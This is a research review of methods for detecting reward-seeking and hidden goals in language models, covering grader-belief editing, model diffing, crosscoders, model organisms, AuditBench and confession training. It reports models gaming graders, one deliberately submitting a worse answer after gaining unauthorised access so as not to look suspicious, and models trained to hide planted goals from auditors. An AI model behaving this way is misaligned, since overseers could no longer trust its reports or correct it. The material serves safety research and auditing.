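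More capable models may also learn to doubt planted beliefs. Højmark and colleagues used language models to scan about 80,000 answers for signs of doubt. They read the highest-scoring answers and found one in which a model wrote that the information about the grader might be a deliberate distraction. The scan could detect only written doubts. In a reply under the forum post, one of the researchers expected training on false documents might stop working on later models, and thought current models could already be trained to notice false facts.

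### What a model's written reasoning reveals

Reading a model's reasoning requires no extra training and sometimes reveals a motive that isn't visible in its answer. According to Højmark and colleagues, the system card (safety report) that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview describes a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers. The model then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

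On tests designed to elicit reward-seeking, the early and late o3 checkpoints reasoned explicitly about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts, and 39% to 42% of their final actions appeared to target the grader. So in at least 7% of transcripts, the model seemed to target the grader without explicitly reasoning about it. These labels came from another language model, which Højmark and colleagues call noisy. The share of transcripts mentioning graders barely changed between the two checkpoints, although the contrastive gap grew.

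Other measures of the model's reasoning did rise. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, the speaker reported that explicit suspicion of being evaluated rose from 2% at the early checkpoint to 20.6% at the late one. OpenAI uses the wider term "metagaming" for reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the story of the task. It found that metagaming increased during part of o3's capabilities training, in games and capability tests as well as alignment tests.

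None of these counts measures reward-seeking, because a model can think about its grader and then ignore it. In a reply to *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a post criticizing this research, the researchers stressed that metagaming is not harmful in itself and that successful reward hacking had remained very rare in training over the same period.

The reasoning can also support opposite readings. In one prompt, the grader supposedly preferred double quotes and OpenAI's leadership preferred single quotes. The late checkpoint reasoned that it might be being tested on whether it would obey the leadership even if that lowered its grade, and used single quotes. It may have done so out of loyalty to the leadership, or to please a hidden grader it imagined behind the stated one. In the discussion of *Metagaming matters for training evaluation and oversight*, one participant describes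 the model finding elaborate interpretations in which a misaligned action is what the developers wanted. A model that was sincerely mistaken about their wishes could write the same thing.

A model may also be aware of the grader without mentioning it. Højmark and colleagues cite the Claude Opus 4.8 system card, which reports that a monitor of the model's internal activations found signs of such awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including cases where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the contrastive method, notes that awareness of a grader is related to reward-seeking but does not directly measure it.

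The later system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 makes the same distinction, in passages a commenter quoted under *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*. Anthropic found that in some coding environments, especially those where the grader was easy to exploit, the model was often aware of a grader without mentioning it in its written reasoning. This awareness usually looked like a passive belief that someone would grade the work, but in some cases the model seemed to be deliberately trying to satisfy the grader.

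Anthropic also suppressed the model's awareness of the grader by altering its activations while it worked. The model earned less reward and showed fewer habits that graders encourage, though those habits were mostly matters of style and presentation. Anthropic saw no severe increase in misaligned behaviour. Making the training environments look more like ordinary use also changed some of these coding habits substantially, but it reduced awareness of the grader at most modestly, so other factors must contribute to the habits.

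## Comparing a model before and after training

Model diffing compares a model with a copy saved before some stage of training to find what that stage changed. This can start without a hypothesis, whereas changing a model's beliefs about its grader tests a motive that researchers already suspect. Researchers can compare the two models' output probabilities, their weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or their activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes a text).

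### The reward that the probabilities imply

The formula for the optimal policy can also be solved for the reward, so a trained model's probabilities imply a reward of β log(π/π_ref), up to a constant for each prompt. A language model writes one token at a time, so this implied reward is a sum with one term per token. The table uses invented probabilities and β = 0.1 for the prompt "Is 91 a prime number?" and the answer "Great question! No."

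| Token | Reference model | Trained model | Ratio | Implied reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great | 2% | 40% | 20 | 0.30 |
| question | 30% | 90% | 3 | 0.11 |
| ! | 60% | 90% | 1.5 | 0.04 |
| No | 50% | 40% | 0.8 | −0.02 |
| . | 50% | 25% | 0.5 | −0.07 |
| Whole answer | | | 36 | 0.36 |

Suppose the plain answer "No." has become four times rarer, which implies a reward of −0.14 plus the same unknown constant as in the flattering version's reward. The constant cancels when the two rewards are compared, and the flattering version leads by 0.50. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that lead corresponds to a reward model's prediction that 62% of raters will prefer the flattering version.

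The terms for single tokens are harder to interpret. RLHF usually scores the whole answer, so a token gains probability if the answers it leads to score well. If answers that open with "Let" usually go on to show their working, and the reward model gives higher scores to answers that do, "Let" becomes more likely even if the word itself has no effect on the score. The small fall for "No" could likewise come from higher scores for a longer wording of the correct answer, so it doesn't show that the reward model penalises the correct answer.

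This calculation needs only the two models' probabilities, but someone has to choose which answers to compare, and a person who never thought of flattery would have no reason to choose these two answers.

### Searching the whole vocabulary

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West et al., 2026) automates the search using logits, the raw scores a network gives every possible next token before converting them to probabilities. At any position in a text, the difference between the two models' logits for a token equals log(π/π_ref) plus a constant that is the same for every token. Ranking tokens by this difference therefore gives the same order as ranking them by implied reward.

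The procedure runs both models over the first 30 tokens of about 1,000 ordinary web texts, 30,000 positions in all. At each position it keeps the 100 tokens whose logits rose most, then ranks tokens by how often they were kept. One test model had learned false facts about baking cakes. Its logit for "cake" was higher than the original model's at 29,862 of the 30,000 positions, by 2.94 on average. A rise of that size makes "cake" about 19 times as likely relative to a token whose logit is unchanged.

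A variant groups tokens that tend to rise together. For a model that had learned false facts about cakes and Python comments, it produced one group about baking and another about code. A third group consisted almost entirely of word fragments in capitals from the headings of the training documents.

The hardest test used a Llama 3.3 70B model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and then to hide those beliefs. Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of them. For example, "chocolate" ranked eighth, and one planted belief was that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate. The results depended on the text used. With multilingual text, the method found colour words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish, and with school mathematics problems it found "odds", which matched a belief about how to write probabilities.

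The tokens give the subject of a belief, but usually not its content. For example, "Kotlin", a programming language, ranked fifth, but the planted belief was that reward models penalise one particular feature of Kotlin code. Kocher and colleagues could match tokens to beliefs because they had the list of planted beliefs. An auditor without that list would see "Kotlin" alongside "for", "in" and several digits, and would still have to question the model to find out what it believed.

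The method can also produce false leads. When developers mix ordinary web text into the finetuning data, pornographic words often become more likely too, which reveals little about what the developers were trying to teach. The method can miss behaviour that the chosen texts never trigger. It requires two models that divide text into the same tokens, and it may fail if a provider reveals only the few most likely tokens at each step.

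### Fitting a reward to observed answers

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a model's observed answers and searches for a reward that would make them optimal, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and searches for a policy. A researcher chooses a form for the reward, such as a weighted sum of features, and works out which policy each candidate would produce. The researcher then adjusts the weights until that policy gives the observed answers about as often as the model does. The resulting function can also score answers the model never gave.

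Suppose a prompt has four possible answers, which the reference model finds equally likely. The trained model gives them with these frequencies:

| | Wrong | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 8% | 17% |
| Long | 25% | 50% |

Training doubles an answer's probability if it is correct and triples it if it is long. At β = 0.1, the reward weights that fit these changes are 0.1 · log 2, or about 0.07, for correctness and 0.1 · log 3, or about 0.11, for length. The model behaves as if its reward gave more weight to length than to correctness.

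The fit is unique here only because all four combinations of correctness and length occur. If every correct answer were long and every wrong one short, the model would give long, correct answers 86% of the time and short, wrong ones 14% of the time, and any two weights that add up to 0.18 would fit equally well. The reward could then be for correctness alone or for length alone. The same problem arose with the two programming models whose tests always matched the task descriptions.

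Even with varied answers, the constant for each prompt remains unknown, and so does the reward's scale unless the developer reveals β. The implied reward also depends on the reference model. If a trained model gives one of two answers 80% of the time and β is 0.1, the implied gap in reward is 0.14 if the reference model was evenly split, but zero if it already had the same preference. Someone without the reference model can easily mistake a habit learned from web text for one that RLHF rewarded.

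Without a KL penalty, the ambiguity is much worse. A policy that always gives answer A is optimal for every reward that ranks A first, by any margin. It is also optimal for a reward that gives every answer the same score, because every policy is optimal for that reward.

All of this assumes that training reached the optimum. Suppose two answers earn equal rewards and started out equally likely, but sampling noise during training has moved their probabilities to 98% and 2%. At β = 0.1, the formula wrongly implies that the first answer earns 0.39 more reward. The opposite error occurs with an excellent answer that training never sampled. Its probability has hardly changed, so the formula underestimates its reward.

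A similar error occurs when behaviour learned under one prompt spreads to others. ChatGPT was rewarded for mentioning goblins only under the Nerdy personality's prompt, but the formula would imply that OpenAI had rewarded it in ordinary conversations too.

One partial check is to compute the implied reward at two late checkpoints. If it changes between them, the run had not settled, though a stable value doesn't prove that it reached the optimum.

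### Which weights change

Comparing weights requires no prompts. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared the weights of public models before and after reinforcement learning and counted how many had stayed the same. They treat DPO and related preference methods as reinforcement learning, including KTO, which learns from judgements of single answers as good or bad.

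| Model | Method | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | DPO | 81.4% |
| Tülu 3 70B | DPO | 95.2% |
| Eurus 7B | KTO | 96.0% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | PPO | 80.8% |
| DeepSeek Math 7B | GRPO | 68.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | GRPO | 86.0% |

Supervised fine-tuning, in contrast, left only 6% to 15% of weights unchanged. The changes from reinforcement learning were spread almost evenly over the layers.

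How many weights change seems to depend more on the training data than on the algorithm. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left 91% of weights unchanged, while DPO on answers unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged. When a model already assigns high probability to the training answers, small adjustments may be enough. Removing the KL penalty and the limit on gradient size made almost no difference (69.8% of weights were unchanged with them and 68.8% without).

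The number format is the main reason to doubt the headline figure. The models store weights in bfloat16, a low-precision 16-bit format, and Mukherjee and colleagues also treat values within 0.00001 of each other as equal. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so a change of less than half that distance can be lost in rounding. A weight counted as unchanged may therefore have changed too little for the format to represent. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same format, so rounding alone can't explain why its results differ from those of reinforcement learning, but it could if reinforcement learning also makes smaller updates.

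A second experiment partly resolves this doubt. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated two training runs, freezing every weight that the original run had left unchanged. Average accuracy was slightly higher than with full training, at 41.9% against 40.3% for a DPO run and 72.2% against 69.8% for a run on mathematics. Any tiny changes to those weights in the original runs were therefore unnecessary for the model's performance on these tests. But the experiment took its list of weights from a completed run, so it doesn't show that anyone could choose them in advance.

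Knowing which weights changed in training is of limited use for finding out what a model has learned. The location of a changed weight doesn't show what the change does, and it depends heavily on the starting model. In two runs from the same model with different data, random seeds and algorithms, 59% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 23% expected by chance. If different objectives change many of the same weights, the location of those weights is weak evidence about the objective.

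### Activation differences on unrelated text

Activations are easier to interpret because researchers can convert them into words. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) ran models on 10,000 web texts before and after finetuning. At each of the first five token positions, they subtracted the original model's activations in a middle layer from the finetuned model's, then averaged the differences over all the texts.

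Averaging the differences between the model before and after finetuning across texts isolates what finetuning adds to every text. If the differences on three texts are (2, 1), (2, −1) and (2, 0), their average is (2, 0). The constant part remains, and the part that depends on the text cancels out.

The researchers interpreted the average in two ways. They inserted it into a prompt designed to make the model name the token that the average most resembles. They also added a multiple of it to the model's activations while the model wrote, a method called steering. One of their models had acquired a preference for cats from training only on number sequences. When they steered this model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about a cat café.

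They then gave these results to GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had learned. A second model graded GPT-5's answers from 1 to 5, where 2 meant the answer had roughly the right subject and 4 or more meant it had many correct details.

| What GPT-5 received | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Activation results, no questions to the models | 82% | 24% |
| Activation results, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
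| No activation results, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

The traces are probably a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can predict the documents better by representing cakes whatever the input. When the researchers replaced the component of the activations along the average difference with the original model's values, all three models tested predicted the finetuning documents worse, and two of them predicted ordinary web text better.

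This also explains why the method fails when web text is mixed into the training data. When the data contained as much web text as documents about false facts, GPT-5's average grade no longer exceeded 2. In one small Llama model, adding a tenth as much web text removed the trace, though the model also learned the false facts less firmly. Kocher and colleagues found that Diff Mining did better than activation differences at every mixture they tried, up to twice as much web text as cake documents. They compared the two methods on only one family of small Qwen models.

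A habit that appears only in certain conversations would also have little effect on the average. For example, a model that agrees with users only when they state an opinion may have almost the same activations as before training on the opening words of a news article.

### Features that only looked new

An average difference is a single direction, but training may change many things at once. A sparse autoencoder separates them. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

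activation ≈ f₁ · d₁ + f₂ · d₂ + … + a constant

Each d is a fixed direction, and each f is how strongly its feature is active on the current text. At any moment, nearly all the f values are zero. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, such as requests for harmful instructions.

Crosscoders, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2024, extend this to two models. The two models share the f values, but each feature has one direction for the original model and another for the trained one. If a feature's direction has zero length in the original model, the feature seems to have appeared during training. Early results contained many such features.

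Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that many of the features that seemed new after chat-tuning were not. The mistake came from the penalty used to keep most features inactive. For each feature, this penalty is the feature's strength multiplied by the combined length of its two directions, one in each model.

This penalty can erase a weak feature. Suppose a feature contributes 1 to the trained model's activation and 0.15 to the original model's, and the crosscoder minimises squared error plus 0.4 times the size of each rebuilt contribution. The best rebuilt size is the true size minus 0.2, or zero if that is negative. The trained model's contribution becomes 0.8 and the original model's becomes zero, so the feature looks new even though both models have it.

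The penalty can also lead the crosscoder to split a shared feature into two, one for each model. A single feature with a direction of length 1 in each model incurs the same penalty as two features that each have a direction of length 1 in only one model. When the crosscoder learns the two features, one of them falsely seems to exist only after training. Minder and colleagues found such pairs with identical directions.

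One proposed correction measures how much a supposedly new feature would help to rebuild the original model's activations, compared with the trained model's. A ratio near zero supports the claim that the feature is new, and a ratio near one means that both models have it. A second correction replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on how many features can be used across a batch of texts, keeping only the most active ones. Splitting a shared feature in two then uses up two places within that limit instead of one.

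The old crosscoder was run on the original and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and found 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat version. Most of them failed the new check, but most of the chat-only features found by the corrected crosscoder passed. One of these responded strongly to "When were you scared?" and much less to "When are people scared?" Others responded to false statements by the user, requests for a particular length, and several kinds of request that the model refuses.

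Minder and colleagues also tested whether these features affect behaviour. They added selected features to the original model's activations, passed them through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how far the predictions were from the chat model's own. Of the top 3,176 features, the half that seemed most specific to chat closed 50% of the gap near the start of an answer, and the other half closed 6%.

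The crosscoder's features capture only part of the difference between the two models. Over full answers, the part of the activations it failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than all its features did. Crosscoders also can't distinguish a concept learned in training from an existing one that now responds to different texts. This limits what they can add to the dispute over whether training creates abilities or makes existing ones more likely to appear.

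### Comparing a model with other developers' models

Outsiders often have no copy of a model from before the training they want to examine. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, instead compare the model with a panel of four instruction-trained models. They train a dictionary of 65,536 features to rebuild the panel's activations. To examine a fifth model, they keep the dictionary fixed and fit only the directions that best rebuild the new model's activations from the panel's features. They then train a small sparse autoencoder on the part of the activations that this fails to rebuild, which should contain whatever the panel lacks.

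They tested this on Mistral and Qwen models with about 7 billion parameters. They used small add-on weights to give each model one of three hidden objectives: promoting an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse, defending Ptolemy's astronomy, or advocating for the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They then ranked the leftover features by how much more active they were on answers that showed the objective than on ordinary answers. In all six runs reported, the top feature corresponded to the planted objective. On the Mistral models, the best-matching feature ranked 12th on average with an ordinary sparse autoencoder and 9th with a crosscoder.

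The suppression test subtracted the six highest-ranked leftover features from the activations while the model wrote. Before the intervention, every answer to the test prompts showed the planted objective. The average share of answers showing it fell to 59% at a strength of 14, 5% at 15, and zero at 16. Subtracting the features only while the model read the prompt had no effect, even at a strength of 64.

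This is good evidence that the features are involved, but weaker evidence that the intervention removes only the objective. The control answers scored zero throughout because they never showed the objective, so they would have scored zero even if the intervention had damaged the model's writing. Wu and Che acknowledge that the intervention can make answers generic, and a sufficiently generic answer would also not mention Lunaria Mousse.

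The search was also easier than a real audit because the test prompts brought out the objective every time, and an auditor with such prompts could learn a lot by reading the answers. The crosscoder compared the altered Mistral model with Llama, so it had to represent every difference between the two families as well as the planted objective. Comparing the altered model with the unaltered Mistral model would have been a fairer test of model diffing.

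### Which results concern preference training

Most of the clearest results come from narrow finetuning, where the data repeats one subject. Preference training uses varied prompts, and its effects may be spread over many small changes in behavior.

| Method | Narrow finetuning | Broad chat, reasoning or preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Diff Mining | False facts and planted beliefs | A model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning |
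| Weight comparison | Not a focus | DPO, KTO, PPO and GRPO models |
| Activation differences | 33 models with planted traits | Little or no trace of chat training |
| Crosscoders | Not a focus | Chat models and some reasoning models |
| Reference atlases | Three planted objectives | Political answers from Qwen |

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* compared the activations of a pretrained model with those of a chat model that had also been trained on false facts. GPT-5 identified the facts about as well as when the comparison covered only the training on false facts. That short, narrow run had left a stronger trace than all the chat training before it. The paper therefore warns against treating success on narrowly finetuned models as evidence about ordinary post-training. The same problem affects many tests with model organisms.

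Diff Mining did find a trace of broader training in a Llama model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. The top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Okay". But this model learned by imitation, and anyone who reads its answers would notice these words, so the result doesn't show that the method would find a subtle preference learned from a reward model.

Reference atlases are most likely to miss habits that RLHF produces in nearly every assistant. If all four panel models flatter their users, the shared dictionary can represent flattery, so flattery will not stand out in what remains after the dictionary is applied to a fifth model.

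It can find differences between developers. In Qwen, Wu and Che found leftover features related to emergency powers and public order. Suppressing these features reduced refusals on a set of political prompts from 100% to 64%. Wu and Che don't know which part of Qwen's training produced them.

The crosscoder results are the best evidence that model diffing can find meaningful changes after broad training. But the Gemma comparison is between the pretrained model and the finished chat model, so it can't separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning from those of reinforcement learning. Starting from the supervised checkpoint would come closer to isolating the effects of RLHF. Researchers could run that comparison now, because the developers of Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 have released checkpoints from before and after preference training.

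## Testing inspection methods on models with planted goals

Nobody has a complete list of what training taught an ordinary chat model, so researchers can't count what an inspection method missed. To get around this, they train a model to have a known trait, then test whether investigators who haven't been told the trait can find it. They call such a model a model organism, a term borrowed from biology, where it refers to species such as fruit flies and mice.

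Planted traits let researchers measure a method's detection rate, or how often it finds a trait that is there. To measure its false-alarm rate, or how often it reports a trait that isn't there, researchers also need models without the trait, and not every test includes them.

### The audit game

In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic asked four teams to investigate a model with a hidden goal. The Anthropic researchers had invented a set of biases that reward models supposedly have. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them, a preference for answers that mention a country's population in brackets, even when it is irrelevant. The Anthropic researchers trained the model to exploit these biases, then not to admit this when questioned.

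Inventing the biases made the test stricter. Someone who knows RLHF might guess that a model flatters its users, but would have no reason to guess that it inserts population figures. A team that named such a bias must have found it by investigating the model.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden goal. The teams had several techniques, including sparse autoencoders. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams identified the goal by inspecting the active features. The same project also introduced a method that needs no access to activations, in which the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model trained to keep a secret in its replies may still reveal it in messages it writes as the user.

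The fourth team did not find the goal, so an audit by a single team can miss one. Four teams are also too few to estimate how often such audits succeed, since three successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. The game can't measure false alarms either, because its only model had a hidden goal.

The investigators' level of access also matters. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a later game, run by Taylor and colleagues, with models that deliberately underperformed on tests. Black-box access, meaning seeing only what a model writes, was not enough to identify them.

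### AuditBench

People can't repeat an audit game once they know the model's planted goal. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with a language model that starts each audit with no memory of earlier ones, and built 56 models for it to investigate.

Researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B to play PRISM-4, a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, show up in ordinary conversation, while others, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only in certain settings. Each behaviour comes in four versions, which combine two ways of planting it with two ways of teaching the model to hide it.

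The researchers planted each behaviour by training on either example conversations or 40,000 synthetic documents describing the behaviour. Many of the resulting models confessed when asked. To reduce these confessions, the researchers prompted a Claude model to play PRISM-4 and got it to confess. They rewrote its confessions to remove the admission, then trained one version of each target model to imitate the rewritten replies. They trained the other version with KTO, which also made the original confessions less likely. The KTO models confessed least.

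The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could chat with its target and use one extra tool or set of tools. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. This rule is generous because a real auditor would also have to follow up the wrong guesses. Every target had a planted behaviour, so the tests did not measure how often the investigator would report one in a model that had none.

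| What the investigator had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of a reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three techniques, without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
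| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper was a second language model that wrote many varied prompts and returned all the target's outputs at once. The techniques improved the investigator's results only with this help. Without it, the investigator never used text completion in two thirds of the runs where it was available. It also often forced the target to begin with words the target would probably have written anyway.

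The investigator's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target model. Averaged over all the tools, it succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that had learned from documents and then been trained to imitate rewritten replies. On models that had learned from conversations and then been trained with KTO, it succeeded 22.2% of the time, and no tool raised its success by more than 2.1 percentage points over chat alone. Text completion with a helper reached 86.6% on the easiest group, perhaps because a model trained on documents about its own behaviour tends to write more of them when given the start of a text.

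Tools that read or alter activations raised average success on the easiest group from 40.2% to 46.9%. On one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. But on the models trained with KTO, these tools made the investigator slightly worse on average.

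Sheshadri and colleagues say one reason for such failures is the tool-to-agent gap, where a tool finds relevant evidence but the investigator doesn't use it well. Seeing that evidence fits a known behaviour is much easier than working out the behaviour from the evidence alone. For one model, which wrote expected test results directly into its programs, the sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of programming contests. The investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour.

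A tool can also distract the investigator with false leads. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator spent its time on those. A more capable investigator might handle clues and false leads better, so the ranking of tools could change as investigators improve. Testing only whether a tool's output contains evidence would miss both problems.

### Teaching a model to confess

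A model that has learned to hide its goals will deny them when an auditor asks. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) tried to make GPT-4.1 more honest by training it on 770 short conversations. In half, the model answered a factual question incorrectly and admitted this when asked. In the other half, it answered correctly and confirmed that the answer was true.

In four long test tasks, the system prompt gave GPT-4.1 a secret goal and told it not to reveal the goal. One goal was to book only American Airlines flights while arranging a conference, although these cost far more. Before the new training, the model always denied having a secret goal. Afterwards it nearly always admitted having one, and when it had none, it falsely confessed in at most 1% of cases. Further questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the goal's details, depending on the task.

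When the researchers trained GPT-4.1 only on the admissions, with the wrong answers supplied as context, it revealed no details on any task. The admissions had to match what the model believed. On hard questions that it consistently got wrong, training it to say its answers were false largely removed the benefit, even though the answers were wrong. Asking the model whether its behaviour was harmful worked less well than asking about hidden goals.

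A weakness of this test is that the secret goals came from the prompt, so to confess, the model only had to repeat text it could still see and disobey an instruction to keep it secret. Training did reduce the model's compliance with system prompts that conflicted with the user's instructions, from 72% to 61%, but Li and colleagues doubt that this general loss of obedience was the main reason for the confessions. They also acknowledge that the method may not work on goals that a model acquires in training, which it may be unable to put into words.

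Dietz and colleagues tested for a goal trained into an open copy of the audit-game model built on Llama 3.3 70B. They gave the model a second, "honest" persona, stored in a small set of add-on weights. These weights stay off while the model answers normally, so training the persona can't change those answers. After each answer, the researchers switch the weights on and ask the persona to review it. The persona writes a short explanation and a verdict of pass or fail.

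| Reviewer | Flagged answers that exploited a bias | Passed clean answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself, without the honest persona | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The model with the honest persona | 96.6% | 95.3% |

The training examples for the persona contained none of the invented biases, yet its reviews often named them. A version trained without any examples of reward hacking, specification gaming, goal misgeneralisation or sycophancy did about as well. Ordinary Llama flagged nearly half of the affected answers from the text alone, so Dietz and colleagues overstate the case when they call the biases invisible to outside reviewers. But the persona did much better, and the biases it named are good evidence that it drew on what the model had learned.

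The method failed to detect made-up statistics unless the persona had been trained on examples of them, possibly because the model doesn't detect that it is making something up. In other cases, the persona described an exploit correctly but passed the answer anyway, arguing that the exploit was legitimate. Petri also persuaded the persona to approve harmful answers, after about four attempts on average. Adding one sentence to the review instruction prevented this for a Qwen model through 50 attempts, but no wording protected a Gemma model.

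Both methods depend on the model being able to describe what it is doing. The audit-game model could name its biases, but a model might have no internal description of a habit such as ChatGPT's mentions of goblins, in which case even an honest persona could not report it.

*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, 2026) looks for a planted goal without relying on the model to confess it. Amram gave a chat model a secret desire to harm the user, told it to behave helpfully anyway, and removed every answer that looked suspicious. He then used the pretrained model to compare how probable each remaining answer was after an introduction saying that the assistant secretly wants to harm the user and after a neutral one. If answers are typically 1.1 times as probable after the harmful introduction, 30 of them together are about 17 times as probable.

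With 30 answers per set, the set from the secretly harmful model scored higher than the set from the ordinary one 94% of the time. GPT-4.1 did no better than chance when asked to tell the two apart. The desire again came from a prompt, and the auditor can test only for a particular intention they already suspect.

### Do planted traits resemble natural ones?

The main objection to all these tests is that a planted trait may be easier or harder to find than one that arises in ordinary training. Narrow finetuning, for example, leaves activation traces that make some planted traits unusually easy to find.

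Szablewski and colleagues measured how much the planting method matters. They gave small OLMo and Gemma models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used up to seven training methods for each quirk and adjusted the training so that nearly all the models showed it about equally often. In the most realistic method, they worked the quirk into the data from OLMo's original DPO stage and reran that stage. They also taught models from one family a quirk by training them to imitate the answers of a model from the other family that already had it.

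| How the model acquired its quirk | Activation oracle revealed it |
|---|---|
| Direct training, average of all methods | 41.1% |
| Quirk worked into the original DPO data | 10.8% |
| Imitating a model trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Imitating a model trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Imitating a model trained with DPO | 5.6% |

A likely reason for the imitators' low rates is that quirk training usually uses text in an unusual style, which the model learns along with the quirk. An imitator learns only from the trained model's answers, which are closer to normal writing.

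No single rule predicted which models would be hard to inspect, because the ranking of training methods changed with the quirk, the model family and the inspection method. Minder and colleagues had found that mixing in unrelated text hides a quirk, but here it lowered the oracle's success in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Chance differences between training runs don't seem to explain this. Reshuffling the training data changed the results very little, although the researchers checked this only for the cake models. All the models had about a billion parameters, so the size of the effects in large models is unknown.

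Planting a trait can also damage a model. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal note by Arcadia Alignment, argues that researchers need more natural model organisms. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) reports that the note found many released organisms had lost some of their ability to follow instructions. The paper also describes two cake models that each showed their quirk 71% of the time. One chatted normally, but the other repeated itself when asked ordinary questions.

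Damage to a model's general knowledge can make its quirk harder to find. Wang and colleagues examined 19 of the models from *The Model Organism Lottery* with the logit lens, which converts a model's activations partway through the network into the words they make most likely. Quirks showed up more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge. A method that fails on a damaged model could therefore still work on a healthy one.

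But this pattern did not hold everywhere. Wang and colleagues also trained medical models to have biases about patients' gender, age or race, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients. A related lens revealed more about the race bias in models that kept more medical knowledge, but less about the gender bias in models that kept better chat ability. So researchers can't simply use a score for an organism's health to correct its inspection results.

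One way to answer the objection is to build better organisms. Wang and colleagues recommend DPO over supervised fine-tuning, and advise against mixing in general chat data without a specific reason, because it made the models' written reasoning less like the original's in all six of their comparisons. They also average the trained weights with the original ones:

W = (1 − q) · W_original + q · W_trained

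At q = 1 this is the trained model, and at q = 0 the trait is gone. In one age-biased model, the bias was as strong at q = 0.8 as at q = 1, while medical accuracy and the naturalness of its reasoning recovered as q fell. Wang and colleagues measure realism by how close a model stays to the original, which is only a proxy, since ordinary preference training also changes a model's style a great deal. They warn that researchers could over-optimise these measures.

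Defenders of artificial organisms reply that realism isn't always the aim. In the discussion of *Three types of model organism*, one participant distinguishes organisms meant to behave like a real case from worst-case organisms, which only need to be at least as hard to investigate as anything an auditor will encounter. A method that finds goals in a true worst-case organism should also find goals that arise naturally.

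This defence works only if the organism is that hard, and the results from the imitators suggest that many published ones are not. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues give a more practical reply. They want researchers to test every tool on many kinds of organism, because nobody knows which kind most resembles a future model with a hidden goal. A tool that works on all of them deserves more trust than one with a high score on a single kind.

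The answer key for these tests can also be wrong. AuditBench's base model already had quirks, so an investigator who found one of those instead of the planted behaviour would get no credit. Højmark and colleagues checked their belief-editing test on a model meant to please users. Early versions of that model reasoned that system instructions outrank users, so a result in the grader's favour didn't necessarily mean the test had failed.

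### What a clean audit is worth

When an audit finds no hidden goal, how much that should reassure anyone depends on the audit's detection rate, its false-alarm rate and how likely a hidden goal was beforehand.

Suppose an auditor examines 1,000 models, of which 100 have a hidden goal. The audit detects 60% of hidden goals and raises a false alarm on 10% of the other models.

| | Alarm | Clean |
|---|---|---|
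| 100 models with a hidden goal | 60 | 40 |
| 900 models without one | 90 | 810 |

Of the 850 models with a clean audit, 40 have a hidden goal. A clean audit therefore lowers the probability of a hidden goal from 10% to 4.7%. An alarm raises it to 40%, so most alarms are false. If half the models had hidden goals to begin with, the probability after a clean audit would be 31%.

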